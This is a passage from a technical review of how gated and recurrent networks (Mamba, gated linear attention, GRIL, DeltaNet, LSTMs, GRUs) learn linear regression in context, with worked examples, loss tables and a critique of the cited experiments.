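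In the original paper's simplest construction, each token already contains the product xₜyₜ, so the recurrence only has to add. The experimenter has done the write's multiplication while preparing the data. When inputs and labels arrive separately, the network must compute the product itself, and it needs the window because ordinary gates on a single token can't do this. The multiplicative read is just as necessary as the windowed write. When Sushma and colleagues removed either one, the loss roughly doubled.

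The versions also differ on nonlinear regression. The original claims an explicit construction for it, while the current one calls the extension approximate and explains why. For example, if the model being fitted passes w · x through a sigmoid, it predicts ½ for every example at w = 0, so the gradient depends on both Σᵢ xᵢ and Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. The state holds only Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so an added hidden layer has to estimate Σᵢ xᵢ from patterns in the training data. For this first step, a few more units that sum the inputs would supply Σᵢ xᵢ directly.

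Even the linear result requires every window to contain an input, its label and the next query in the expected places, which ordinary text does not guarantee.

### Gates that weight the examples

The memory units in these constructions never forget. Many practical recurrent layers let old content fade, at a rate that depends on the input. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, work out what this does to the gradient step. They study gated linear attention, a family in which they include versions of Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language-model architecture. In its simplest form, the state follows

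Mₜ = gₜ Mₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The query then multiplies the state as usual.

By the time the layer reads the state, every later gate has multiplied the contribution of example i once. With N examples and the query at position N + 1, the prediction is

ŷ = η Σᵢ ωᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · q), where ωᵢ = gᵢ₊₁ gᵢ₊₂ … g_{N+1}

This is one gradient step on a weighted loss, in which ωᵢ multiplies the squared error on example i. The key and query matrices can also correct for uneven spread in the inputs, as in ordinary linear attention. In the small example, a gate of 0.5 at the second token and 1 at the query halves the first example's contribution. The state goes from (2, 0) to (2, 1), and the output at the query is 4 instead of 5.

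These gates only change how much each example counts. The write and read already form the products that the gradient step needs, whereas in Zucchet and colleagues' network the gates form them.

If all the examples follow the same rule, equal weights are best. Li and colleagues therefore study prompts that mix examples from several related rules. For standard normal inputs and rules in D dimensions, they find that the best weights are

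ω = (R + (D + σ² + 1) I)⁻¹ r

where R contains the correlations between the rules behind the examples, r contains their correlations with the query's rule, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. With a single rule and no noise, every weight comes out as 1/(N + D + 1), the learning rate found earlier for the best cubic predictor.

Gating can help a lot when some examples are irrelevant. In one such case, a prompt has 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, where the first 20 follow an unrelated rule and the last 20 follow the query's rule. By Li and colleagues' formulas, the best ungated layer has about 0.76 times the error of predicting zero. A gated layer that erases its state after the first 20 examples reduces this to about 0.51.

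The same gate does not help if the relevant examples come first. Multiplying by more gates, each between 0 and 1, can only shrink an example's weight, so an earlier example can never count for more than a later one. Li and colleagues prove that vector gates, which let different parts of the state fade at different rates, remove this restriction because the layer can store different tasks in different parts of its state. Their proofs assume special tokens that mark the boundaries between tasks, and layers trained without these tokens did worse in their experiments.

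Stacking gated layers gives a different result from repeating the batch gradient step. Each layer passes on the errors that remain after its step, but a recurrent layer computes the error on example i from only the first i examples. In the small example, without fading, the first layer leaves an error of 1 on the first label, whereas the batch step would leave 0.5. A second layer that works from these errors predicts 1.5 instead of 1.25. The 1.5 excludes a further decay term that Li and colleagues derive from the query token's own output. Sushma and colleagues' stack avoids the discrepancy because it stores S separately and applies it only at the read, after processing all the examples.

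## What trained gated networks learned, read from their weights

A gated network with the right weights can compute the gradient step, but training might not find those weights. Zucchet and colleagues trained their simplified gated linear network on two tasks, imitating an attention layer and solving in-context regression. They worked out from the weights which function each trained network computed.

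A gated network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. One can reorder its units, double a row of one gate matrix and halve the matching row of the other, or mix the units that hold the query, as long as a later matrix undoes the mixing. Zucchet and colleagues therefore could not compare the trained weights directly with the constructed ones, as von Oswald and colleagues had done for attention after correcting for one scaling factor. They looked instead for properties that these changes do not affect.

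### Imitating an attention layer

In this experiment, a gated network with 100 units learned to reproduce the four outputs of a teacher, a linear attention layer with fixed random weights. The inputs were sequences of 32 tokens, each with four normally distributed entries, and no sequence was repeated during training. After almost a million training steps, the gated network's loss was about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

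A loss this small shows that the student matches the teacher on typical inputs, but it could still differ on unusual ones or compute the same outputs differently. So Zucchet and colleagues examined the student's weights. Training could have given each unit any decay factor between 0 and 1, but only units with a decay of 1 or 0 affected the output, as in the construction.

To see what these units contained, the researchers fitted linear regressions that predicted the teacher's key-value products from the units with decay 1, and its queries from the units with decay 0. Both fits left less than a ten-millionth of the variance unexplained. The good fits alone don't prove much, because a network can carry information it never uses.

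Zucchet and colleagues therefore also compared the two networks on a single token. For this input, the teacher's output is a polynomial of degree three in the token's entries, while the student's can have degree four. A polynomial of degree up to four in four entries has 70 coefficients. They computed these for each output of both networks, and the two sets differed by about 0.04% of their magnitude. Polynomials with nearly equal coefficients also stay close well outside the training range.

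The comparison doesn't show which two of a token's entries the network wrote and which one it used for the read, because the product of the three is the same either way when the same token is both example and query. A student that confused these roles could pass the test, but it would do badly on full sequences, where the stored tokens differ from the current one. The tiny training loss rules out this confusion.

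Many of the student's weights had shrunk to zero during training, so Zucchet and colleagues could remove 86 of the 100 units without changing its function. The remaining 14 were ten that summed products and four that held the query, exactly as in the compact construction for d = 4. The output gate kept 13 of its 100 products, and three of those could be merged into one, leaving 11. The original construction uses 16. (Ten would be enough. In a symmetric matrix, the entry in row j and column k also appears in row k and column j, so its product with the sum of query entries j and k can serve both rows. The diagonal products then remove the surplus.)

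Fourteen units can represent the teacher, but a student that starts with only 14 does not reliably learn to match it. Zucchet and colleagues found that training needed about twice the minimum number of units. The student also needed fewer units when the teacher's attention matrices had low rank. With 12-dimensional tokens and rank-6 matrices, the loss dropped once the student had about 42 units, the number in the low-rank construction. A full-rank teacher of the same size would need 90.

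These networks are very small, and the general construction needs on the order of d⁴ weights for d-dimensional tokens, so it is hard to say what training would find when d is several hundred. Zucchet and colleagues leave open whether attention layers in real models have low enough rank for this compression to help.

### Learning regression from examples alone

The regression task trained the network only to make correct predictions, whereas the target in the imitation task was attention. Each prompt had 12 examples, followed by a query with zeros in place of its labels. Each example's three inputs and three labels were joined into one token. The network had 80 units.

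After training, the network's loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for one gradient step with the best learning rate. When Zucchet and colleagues computed the polynomial for the first label y₁, only the terms y₁x₁², y₁x₂² and y₁x₃² had non-negligible coefficients. The subscripts number the entries of a single token. The one-step formula gives these same terms when a token is both example and query. Their coefficients were about 0.0682, and all the others together were about a twentieth the size of these three.

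In the gradient step, this coefficient is the learning rate, so one can calculate what it should be. For N examples in D dimensions, with uniformly distributed inputs of variance 1, the best learning rate is

η = 1/(N + D − 1/5)

For normal inputs, the last term was +1 instead of −1/5. Uniform inputs have no extreme values, so a larger step is safe. With 12 uniform examples in three dimensions, η is 1/14.8, or 0.0676.

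The same calculation gives an expected loss of ½ × 2.8/14.8 = 0.0946 per label, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. The two measured losses lie on either side of this value, so the difference between the network and gradient descent is sampling noise. The excess of about 1% in the network's coefficients is real, because they varied by only about 0.0001 between training runs. One possible reason is that the decay factors are slightly below 1, so old examples fade a little and new ones must count for more. A 1% error in the learning rate adds less than 0.0001 to the loss.

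The match is close, but a well-trained network of this kind could have learned little else. Its output is a polynomial of degree four or less, and the earlier sign-flipping argument shows that only terms of odd degree can help, which leaves polynomials of degree three or less. The one-step formula is the best of these. Any training run that fully succeeds must therefore end at in-context gradient descent, so the experiment mainly tested whether training would succeed.

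Zucchet and colleagues also varied the number of units to test how few the network needed to do this. Its loss reached that of the gradient step when it had about as many units as the low-rank construction. Their formula gives 12 units for this task, nine for the products of labels and inputs and three for the query.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for gradient steps that weight the examples and correct for uneven inputs. Under mild conditions, exactly one such algorithm is best for a given distribution of prompts. Its parameters are unique only up to scale, because doubling all the example weights and halving the correction changes no prediction.

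The result also depends on the data. The inputs were equally spread in every direction, so the best correction was to multiply by a single number. With uneven inputs, a gated network would presumably learn a correction matrix, as Zhang and colleagues' linear attention did, and would no longer match a plain gradient step.

### A proof for Mamba

These experiments show what training found in particular runs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, instead prove where training leads for one Mamba layer. The tokens again join each input to its label, and the inputs and rules are normally distributed. Starting from random weights, the trained layer ends up with a state that acts like a weight vector w and changes with each example by

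w ← αw + (1 − α)β yᵢxᵢ

where α = 2^(−1/N) and β is a constant that depends on N and the dimension. At the query, the layer outputs the dot product of this vector, after one further decay, with the query.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a variant of online gradient descent and contrast it with the mechanism of transformers. Online gradient descent takes a separate step for each example, based on the error that the current weights make on it:

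w ← w + η(yᵢ − w · xᵢ)xᵢ

Mamba's update shrinks the whole state by the same fraction at every example, whatever the prediction error. A gradient step on a single example instead subtracts a multiple of (w · xᵢ)xᵢ, where w · xᵢ is the prediction. That term averages to w over normal inputs, so the two updates agree on average but differ on any particular prompt. Like the gated layers that Li and colleagues analyze, the trained layer computes one batch gradient step on a weighted loss, in which the earliest example counts about half as much as the latest.

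Jiang and colleagues build the fading into their proof by fixing the decay rate in advance and training only the matrices and biases that control the write and the read. Given that rate, the layer learns the best possible overall scale (this can be checked from their formula for β), and with many examples the unequal weights are no worse than losing about 4% of the examples. Since equal weights are best when all the examples follow one rule, a layer that could also train its decay would probably learn to fade less. The contrast with transformers therefore looks weaker than Jiang and colleagues suggest.

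They also argue that S4 cannot learn in context, because its matrices do not depend on the input. Counting degrees leads to the same conclusion for a single S4 layer, since its output is linear in the prompt. The argument does not cover deep networks with nonlinear functions between S4 layers.

### Products between neighbouring tokens

Tian and colleagues built the window and the outer product into their GRIL network, so the network mainly has to learn which tokens to multiply. They trained a one-layer network from random weights on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, where inputs and labels alternate. Its loss was 0.206, compared with 0.207 for one gradient step.

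They also compared how the two predictions change with the query. A gradient step predicts w₁ · q, whose derivative with respect to q is w₁, so the comparison shows whether the network has in effect found the same weights from the examples. The match was close, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training. The trained write, decay and read parameters also agreed with the constructed ones.

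The table lists the losses Tian and colleagues report for this task. These losses come from several experiments with separate test prompts, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

| Predictor | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.411 |
| GRIL without the windowed write or without the multiplicative read | 0.414 |
| One batch gradient step | 0.207 |
| GRIL, one layer | 0.206 |
| Online gradient descent, one pass through the examples | 0.160 |
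| DeltaNet, one layer | 0.154 to 0.158 |
| Ten batch gradient steps | 0.105 |
| GRIL, four layers | 0.092 |
| DeltaNet, four layers | 0.030 to 0.031 |
| Least squares | 0.000 |

Tian and colleagues compared GRIL with one step of Newton's method to show that GRIL had learned gradient descent and not some stronger method. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss, reached 0.114. The comparison adds little, because a one-layer GRIL is a cubic polynomial and can't invert the matrix that Newton's method needs. The 0.114 is also puzzling, because a full Newton step on a squared loss is the same as least squares, which has almost no error on these noiseless prompts. They presumably used a weakened version of the step.

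With more layers, GRIL no longer matches plain gradient descent. Four layers reached 0.092, which is between the 0.118 reached by four tuned steps of plain gradient descent and the 0.076 reached by the modified method. Von Oswald and colleagues' stacks of linear attention had closely matched that modified method.

A sweep over window sizes is harder to interpret. Only a window of three tokens matched the gradient step, while windows of one, four and five tokens all had losses of about 0.84. A shorter window can't hold the three tokens, but a network with a longer window could ignore the extra ones, so Tian and colleagues attribute the longer windows' failure to training. If these losses are on the same scale as the other losses, they are about twice the loss of always predicting zero, which any of the networks could do by setting its output weights to zero. Training must then have gone badly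 wrong, and the sweep is weak evidence about the value of a short window.

None of these networks had to match labels to inputs. Zucchet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues put each input and its label in one token, while GRIL relies on a fixed order of tokens. Without such a layout, a network would have to match each input to its label before multiplying them, and these experiments don't show that a network can learn to do this.

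### Removing the multiplications

If the gradient step depends on multiplication, removing the multiplication should worsen performance. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on a version of the linear recurrent unit with gates on both sides of the recurrence. They replaced the gates with ordinary networks that had one hidden layer and the same total number of parameters. Performance dropped sharply, both in imitating attention and in regression.

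Ordinary hidden units can approximate products, so the replacement doesn't make the algorithm impossible. The result shows that, at this size and with this training method, networks learn it much better with gates. Zucchet and colleagues also added an input gate to the unit, which normally has only an output gate. This gave it a second place to multiply and greatly improved its results on both tasks. By contrast, connecting all the units of their simplified network to one another, so that each state could depend on all the others, made little difference to imitation.

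GRIL's loss doubled when Tian and colleagues removed either the windowed write or the multiplicative read. The new loss of 0.414 is about what one gets by always predicting zero, so the reduced networks had learned almost nothing. In a simpler version with one label per example, the loss rose from 0.209 to 0.426, whether they removed one multiplication or both.

The sign-flipping argument predicts this collapse, since without either multiplication no remaining term is correlated with the answer.

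The factor of two depends only on the size of the prompts. For ten examples in ten dimensions, the best single step leaves 9.8/19.8, or about 49%, of the error from predicting zero. With 40 examples it would leave about 20%, so removing a multiplication would make the loss five times as large.

These removals are the most direct evidence in this group that the algorithm needs both multiplications, because they leave the rest of the network unchanged. But GRIL has no other way to form the missing products. A network with ordinary nonlinear layers might, so removing one gate there might only make the algorithm harder to learn.

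### When training finds another algorithm

DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which stores only the difference between a label and what the state already predicts for its input. Tian and colleagues trained it on the same regression task, with a short convolution (a weighted sum of neighbouring tokens) so it could combine inputs with labels. One layer reached 0.154 to 0.158 and four layers reached about 0.03, both clearly better than one gradient step. A variant with a forgetting gate did about as well.

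Tian and colleagues conclude that these networks use a different and more aggressive update. That seems right, but the update may still be a form of gradient descent. Applying the delta rule to each example in turn is online gradient descent, and one pass of it had a loss of 0.160 on this task, very close to the one-layer DeltaNet's. Tian and colleagues report DeltaNet's losses but no analysis of its weights, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

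The two methods differ on the small example from earlier. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first pair, (1, 0) with label 2, moves the weights from zero to (1, 0). These weights already give the correct label of 1 for the second input, (1, 1), so the second pair changes nothing. The prediction for the query (1, 2) is then 1, while the batch step gives 2.5 and the correct answer is 0. Each correction depends on the earlier ones, so the degree of the polynomial grows by two with every example, and the limit on cubic predictors does not apply.

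Zucchet and colleagues' own network also departed from linear attention on a different task, associative recall. In this task, a prompt lists pairs of symbols and then repeats the first symbol of one pair, and the network must name the second. Linear attention can do this by storing a product for each pair. With eight possible symbols in each position, its matrix of products has 64 entries.

The gated network solved the task with about nine units. Training gave each first symbol a numerical code. For each possible second symbol, one unit with decay 1 stored the code of the first symbol paired with it, and one unit with decay 0 held the code of the query. The output gate computed the negative squared difference between the query's code and each stored code. Suppose the units for A, B and C have stored the codes 3, 1 and 2, and the query's code is 1. The outputs are −4, 0 and −1, and the largest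 belongs to B, the correct answer.

This algorithm relies on multiplication as much as the gradient step does. The input gate selects the unit that stores the code, and the output gate squares it. But squaring a stored code multiplies two stored products, which gives a degree-four term that a single layer of linear attention can't form. So a trained network can use both gates without computing attention or a gradient step.

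The task made this shortcut possible because each symbol appeared only once and only the largest output counted, so many different functions could give perfect answers. In regression, every error in the predicted number adds to the loss, and the symmetric data left a single best function for a network of this kind.

Zucchet and colleagues nevertheless describe the recall algorithm in their main text as similar to that of linear attention. That description better fits another network they trained, which had a side gate instead of an output gate. This network did store products of the two symbols and multiply them by the query, but it seems to have encoded the symbols more compactly. As a result, each stored pair also produced a negative value in a wrong place, as large as the positive value in the right one. The negative value does no harm when only the largest output counts, but it would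 be an error in regression.

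## Comparisons of architectures on in-context tasks

Zucchet and colleagues could read an algorithm from the weights because their networks were tiny. For larger networks, researchers have mostly trained several architectures on the same task and compared their errors.

Recurrent networks learned from examples in their input long before transformers existed. Cotter and Conwell argued in 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn, and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained LSTMs to learn functions from examples. Researchers in this tradition designed the training so that a network had to learn from its input to do well. GPT-3 was a surprise because nobody had designed its training for this. The ability became widely known just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, so it was natural to suspect that attention was responsible.

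### Two early results on LSTMs

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) trained transformers and LSTMs on sequences from a family of hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes at random. Each training document came from one member of the family, so a network could better predict later tokens by identifying that member. Each test prompt joined short examples from a single member. Both architectures learned in context.

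The LSTM's success depends on the length of the examples, though. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) reports a later test of both architectures on the same dataset. With three-token examples, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 0.43 with no examples to 0.38 with 64, while the transformer's rose from 0.50 to 0.65. With five-token examples, both improved, and the LSTM's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.76 after eight examples.

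Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, got a negative result for recurrent networks. They trained networks to label handwritten characters, with eight labelled images in each prompt before the query. In most prompts the query's class also appeared three times among the examples. The test used two new classes with randomly assigned labels, so a network could only succeed by using the prompt. The transformer learned to do this. Vanilla RNNs and LSTMs of the same depth, width and parameter count never did better than chance. (Lee and colleagues swap the two papers in their introduction and credit Chan's group with the LSTM's success.)

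The two results don't contradict each other, because the training differed. In the character task, each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could also do well by memorizing the labels. The experiment therefore tested whether a network learns in context when it could memorize instead. Chan and colleagues found that the transformer was also better at memorizing, which is evidence against the explanation that recurrent networks prefer to memorize.

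Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more training runs, and a few of the recurrent networks succeeded. When 90% of the prompts repeated the query's class, the best vanilla RNN, LSTM and GRU runs reached peak accuracies of 0.68, 0.67 and 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. All three then fell back towards chance with further training. Lee and colleagues attributed these successes to luck with the training settings. RetNet, a form of linear attention in which old content fades, learned the task in context in only 2 of 108 runs, even though it has all the multiplications that a gradient step needs.

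### Thirteen architectures on linear regression

Memorization does not help on linear regression. Lee and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 32 examples, with inputs and labels alternating. For each architecture and input dimension, they ran 27 combinations of depth, learning rate and random seed. For architectures with far fewer parameters than the rest, they added nine runs at a larger size.

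With five-dimensional inputs, the best run of each of the thirteen architectures had a squared error of 0.07 or less after 31 examples, compared with about 5 for always predicting zero. With 20-dimensional inputs, the errors varied much more between architectures. The table gives the squared error after 31 examples in 20 dimensions, where always predicting zero would give an error of about 20.

| Architecture | Where it multiplies input-dependent quantities | Best run | Average of all runs |
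|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | Nowhere | 8.08 | 15.94 |
| S4 | Nowhere in the recurrence | 5.23 | 10.12 |
| GRU | Gates on the state | 4.94 | 13.52 |
| LSTM | Gates on the state | 4.39 | 13.79 |
| H3 | Before and after a linear recurrence | 0.96 | 3.01 |
| Mamba | Write and read of a linear recurrence | 0.03 | 2.55 |
| RetNet | Write and read of a linear recurrence | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 (transformer) | Softmax attention | 0.01 | 0.42 |

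Only Mamba, RetNet and the two transformer designs matched ridge regression, which is least squares with an extra term inside the matrix inverse. Ridge regression has almost no error here, since 31 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine 20 weights.

Lee and colleagues say that the older recurrent networks' good results were hard to replicate and came from a few lucky combinations of settings. In the last two columns, the LSTM's average error is about three times its best. Mamba's average error is also far above its best, so bad settings hurt it too, but its average is still lower than the LSTM's best.

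The ranking changes when prompts are longer than those used in training. With 127 examples, the best GRU's error falls to 1.61 and the best LSTM's to 2.25, while Mamba's rises to 26.73, which is worse than predicting zero. A single gradient step would also do badly at this length. Its formula adds up a term for every example, so a learning rate that suits 31 examples is much too large for 127. With the learning rate fixed at its best value for 31 examples, the error at 127 would be about 61. Mamba's large error therefore does not rule out that it was doing something like gradient descent.

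### Does the ranking follow multiplication?

In the best runs in the table, error roughly falls as architectures allow more multiplication between inputs. The vanilla RNN, which has none, does worst. The gated LSTM and GRU nearly halve its error, and the networks that multiply on both sides of a linear recurrence do far better still.

But there are several exceptions. S4 comes close to the GRU although its recurrence has no input-dependent multiplication, and its average run is better than that of the GRU or the LSTM. It presumably approximates products with the nonlinear functions between its layers. (Some versions of S4 also put a gate after the recurrence, which would make it a less clean exception.)

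DynamicConv, a convolutional network, computes its mixing weights from the current token and multiplies neighbouring tokens by them. Despite this multiplication between inputs, its best run had an error of 16.58 after 15 examples in 20 dimensions, compared with 10.96 for the vanilla RNN. This may be because a convolution only reaches a fixed distance back. The GRU's gates also helped little on another of Lee and colleagues' tasks, sorting points into eight clusters. After 31 examples, the best GRU got 24% right, the best vanilla RNN 23% and the best LSTM 42%.

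In five dimensions, the vanilla RNN's average error across runs was 0.26, lower than the gated networks' (1.36 for the LSTM and 1.34 for the GRU). One would expect the opposite if gates mainly made the algorithm easier to learn. Averages this high could result if about a quarter of the gated runs learned nothing, perhaps because stacks of up to 12 LSTM or GRU layers are hard to train.

So having some multiplication does not predict success very well, and where the network multiplies seems to matter more. H3, Mamba and RetNet can all store a product in a persistent linear state, then multiply that state by something computed from the query, as in the constructions for the gradient step. But this pattern is weaker evidence than the earlier removal experiments, because these networks also have larger states and are easier to train than an LSTM.

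### Networks with neither gates nor attention

*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) tests networks with no built-in multiplication between inputs. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary hidden layers that receives the whole prompt as one long list of numbers. Another is the MLP-Mixer, which alternates between an MLP that mixes the features within a token and an MLP that mixes tokens.

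Tong and Pehlevan compared MLPs, Mixers and transformers on noisy linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs. They compared the networks by the total computation spent on training rather than at equal parameter counts. With enough computation, all three came close to the error of the best possible ridge regression. With less, transformers did somewhat better, though their results overlapped a good deal with those of the other two.

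They also checked that the networks were learning from the prompt. When the training rules came from a small fixed pool, all three architectures learned to pick the rules from the pool that best fit the examples, and did badly on new rules. As the pool grew, all three switched to something close to ridge regression, which also works on new rules. The transformer switched at a somewhat smaller pool size than the other two.

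These results refute the claim that a network needs explicit multiplicative units to learn regression in context. But a network that closely matches ridge regression must still approximate the products, so the results don't show that multiplication is unnecessary. Tong and Pehlevan show that training finds such an approximation, and that for short prompts this takes about as much computation as training a transformer.

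On prompts with more than 26 examples, the plain MLP failed to learn in context at all, and its error approached that of always predicting zero. The Mixer stayed near the optimum even on very long prompts, where it was steadier than the transformer.

Weight sharing is a likely explanation. The plain MLP has separate weights for every position in the prompt, so it must learn the product of label and input separately for each example. The Mixer applies the same feature-mixing weights to every token. If a token contains both an input and its label, the Mixer can learn the product once and use it for every example, much as linear attention does with its key and value matrices. On this reading, attention helps here mainly because it repeats one operation across the examples, and explicit multiplication matters less.

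Unlike a recurrent network, though, the Mixer has the whole prompt available and doesn't have to compress it into a fixed-size state, so its success is weak evidence about whether a recurrent network needs gates.

### A regression task that also tests memory

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, compared three recurrent networks with a transformer on a variant of regression. Each label is y = βx + u, where β is the slope for that prompt and u is noise. After the examples, the prompt names one of them and gives a new input x′. The network must predict what the label of that example would have been if its input had been x′ and its noise had stayed the same. The answer is

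y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

where x and y belong to the named example. Each token holds five numbers, and each of the five coordinates has its own separate slope.

The transformer had 12 layers and the recurrent networks had three, all of width 256. The transformer improved fastest over the first few examples. From 17 examples on, the vanilla RNN had a significantly higher error than the LSTM, the GRU and the transformer, which did not differ significantly from one another.

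This task makes it hard to tell why the gates helped. The prompt doesn't indicate which example matters until the end, so the network has to store all of them. A prompt can contain 50 examples of ten numbers each, or 500 numbers, and the vanilla RNN's three layers hold 768 in total. Gates that protect stored content would help even if they never multiplied a label by an input.

Because of how the data are generated, a network can also estimate the slope roughly without multiplying labels by inputs. For each coordinate, Miller and colleagues draw a number θ between −6 and 6, then draw the slope, the inputs and the noise from normal distributions centred on θ. The average input is therefore a rough estimate of the slope, and a network can compute it by addition alone. Using θ itself as the slope would reduce the average squared error to 25, compared with 169 for always predicting zero. The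 network still has to multiply its estimate of the slope by x′ − x, but it needs to multiply labels by inputs only to reduce the remaining error.

The order was reversed on another task in the same paper, in which the networks had to continue simulated populations of predators and prey from a changed starting point. The vanilla RNN had the lowest error and the transformer the highest, although the differences were within the margin of error.

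Miller and colleagues also trained a transformer without its attention layers, and its error never fell below that of predicting zero. This is compatible with the success of Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs, because the MLP layers in a transformer process each token separately. Without attention, the last token has no access to the examples.

### Matching parameters but not memory

None of the comparisons so far gives the networks equal amounts of memory. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a transformer layer of width 64 stores a key and a value for each of the 63 tokens in a prompt with 31 examples, or 8,064 numbers. A layer of their larger GRU stores 128. Least squares in 20 dimensions needs the 210 distinct entries of the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and the 20 entries of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, or 230 numbers. The GRU's five layers together can hold these, but no single layer can. Memory could therefore account for some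 of the gap between the GRU and the transformer.

Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, compare newer recurrent networks by the kind of gating they use. Their sequences come from artificial grammars in which one symbol can stand for several hidden states, and the network must identify the hidden state from context. Some versions add distracting symbols. They find that gates and fast forgetting help with recall, and that updates that mix different parts of the state are critical for generalization but unnecessary for ignoring distracting symbols.

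They also find that softmax attention still does best, and attribute this to its memory, which grows with the sequence. This leaves open how the networks would rank with equal storage. The recurrent networks also differ in how much they can store. In the largest configurations, Mamba's state has 64 numbers per channel, while that of its successor, Mamba2, has 128.

The grammar task also differs from in-context regression because its training and test sequences come from the same grammar. A network can store the rules in its weights and then needs the context only to determine its current position in the grammar. A more direct test would train networks with the same number of state values on in-context regression and vary only where they multiply.

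### What the errors reveal about the algorithm

A network may be running a different algorithm from a known one even when their errors match. The table compares the error of Lee and colleagues' best vanilla RNN run in 20 dimensions with the lowest error a single gradient step can reach, calculated with the earlier formula (D + 1)/(N + D + 1).

| Examples | Best vanilla RNN | Best single gradient step |
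|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| 15 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| 31 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The results in lower dimensions make it doubtful that the vanilla RNN had learned to take a gradient step, although the numbers above are consistent with one. With ten-dimensional inputs and 31 examples, the best single step leaves an error of 2.6, while the best vanilla RNN reached 0.6. In five dimensions, the errors are 0.81 and 0.02. A network of the same design can evidently learn something better than one step, so in 20 dimensions it may have been partway to a different algorithm when training ended.

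In the five-dimensional results, the best runs of all thirteen architectures had errors far below the 0.81 of a single step, so those networks, like Garg and colleagues' transformer, cannot have been taking one plain gradient step.

Networks that reach the optimum are even harder to tell apart by their errors, because on typical prompts Mamba, RetNet and the transformers all give nearly the same predictions as ridge regression, regardless of their intermediate computations.

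Changing the prompt can distinguish some of the candidate algorithms. Doubling every example's input and label, but not the query, leaves the underlying rule unchanged, so least squares gives the same prediction. A single gradient step multiplies each label by its input, so its prediction becomes four times as large. In the earlier small example, it goes from 2.5 to 10, while least squares stays at 0. Von Oswald and colleagues and Tian and colleagues ran related tests in which they changed the scale of the inputs.

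## Why vanilla RNNs and LSTMs struggle to learn the gradient step

A single LSTM layer can closely approximate linear self-attention. Yet when Zucchet and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate a linear self-attention layer, the LSTMs did about as badly as GRUs, which have no parameter setting that reproduces the layer exactly. A lack of multiplication can't explain the LSTMs' poor results, because their gates perform multiplication.

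A GRU can also approximate the gradient step, with weights as extreme as the LSTM's, but training doesn't find those weights in either model. Possible causes include the squashing functions, the size of the state, the need to hold an input until its label arrives, and training signals that fade over time.

### Imitating attention and solving regression

In the imitation test, the teacher was a linear attention layer with six-dimensional tokens. Each student had a linear layer to read the tokens, one or two recurrent layers and a linear readout. Zucchet and colleagues left out the normalization and skip connections of practical networks to keep the students close to the teacher. They found that nonlinearity made imitation worse.

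On in-context regression, the nonlinear gated networks had lower errors than one gradient step when they had enough parameters, and the GRU did best. This is more impressive because the test rules had twice the variance of the training rules. A gradient step's prediction is proportional to the labels, so its relative error stays the same for larger rules, while the relative error of a network with squashing units can change outside the range it was trained on.

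These networks therefore struggle to learn one algorithm, but not necessarily the task. Beating a single gradient step was also fairly easy here. The 12 noiseless examples, with three inputs each, determine the rule completely, yet the best single step still leaves 19% of the error from predicting zero. A network can therefore get a lower error with a rough version of a better method. When a network is trained to imitate the step, any departure from it is penalized, even one that improves the predictions.

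One better method is online gradient descent, which corrects the weights after every example. With a well-chosen learning rate, each example multiplies the expected squared error on this task by about 0.74, so 2.6% of the initial error remains after 12 examples.

There is some evidence that LSTMs learn something of this kind. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* finds that LSTMs' errors resemble those of online gradient descent more than those of methods that use all the examples at once. Similar errors are weak evidence of a similar algorithm, but such an algorithm would fit the regression results.

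The GRU's structure suits online correction particularly well. In the form that Zucchet and colleagues describe, one gate multiplies the old state by a function of the current input, and a matrix then sums the results. If the state holds weights w, this sum can be the prediction w · x. The candidate can subtract the prediction from the label, and the other gate can multiply the remaining error by x and add a little of it to the state. Apart from squashing and leakage, that is the online update. (Many software libraries apply the first gate after the matrix instead, and the same sum then takes more units.)

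A single LSTM layer can't do this as directly, because none of its gates multiplies the old state by the new input before the candidate forms. This might be why the GRU performed better, but nobody seems to have checked the trained weights.

Among variants of the linear recurrent unit, those that imitated attention better were also better at regression. The GRU does not fit this pattern, so a network's ability to imitate attention is a poor general measure of how well it learns in context.

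### Products from units that squash

A vanilla RNN has to build each product from several tanh units and store the running sum in tanh units, which shrink the values they hold. If a unit passes a value of 0.1 to itself with a weight of 1, the value falls to about 0.089 after 40 steps. A value of 0.01 loses only about 0.1% over the same number of steps. Storing smaller values therefore reduces the proportional loss, but the readout must magnify them more, which also magnifies any noise.

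In *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, Petrov, Lamb and colleagues (2024) compare recurrent networks with and without gates. They wrote two programs that compile into the networks' weights. One approximates any continuous function that the prompt describes as a grid of cells with a value for each. The other looks up a sequence of tokens in a dictionary that the prompt supplies. Both work without gates, so gates are not necessary for this kind of in-context learning either.

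However, the ungated networks are fragile. Both programs rely on a conditional, which returns a value t if a condition c is 1 and a value f if c is 0. Without gates, and for values that are never negative, the network computes
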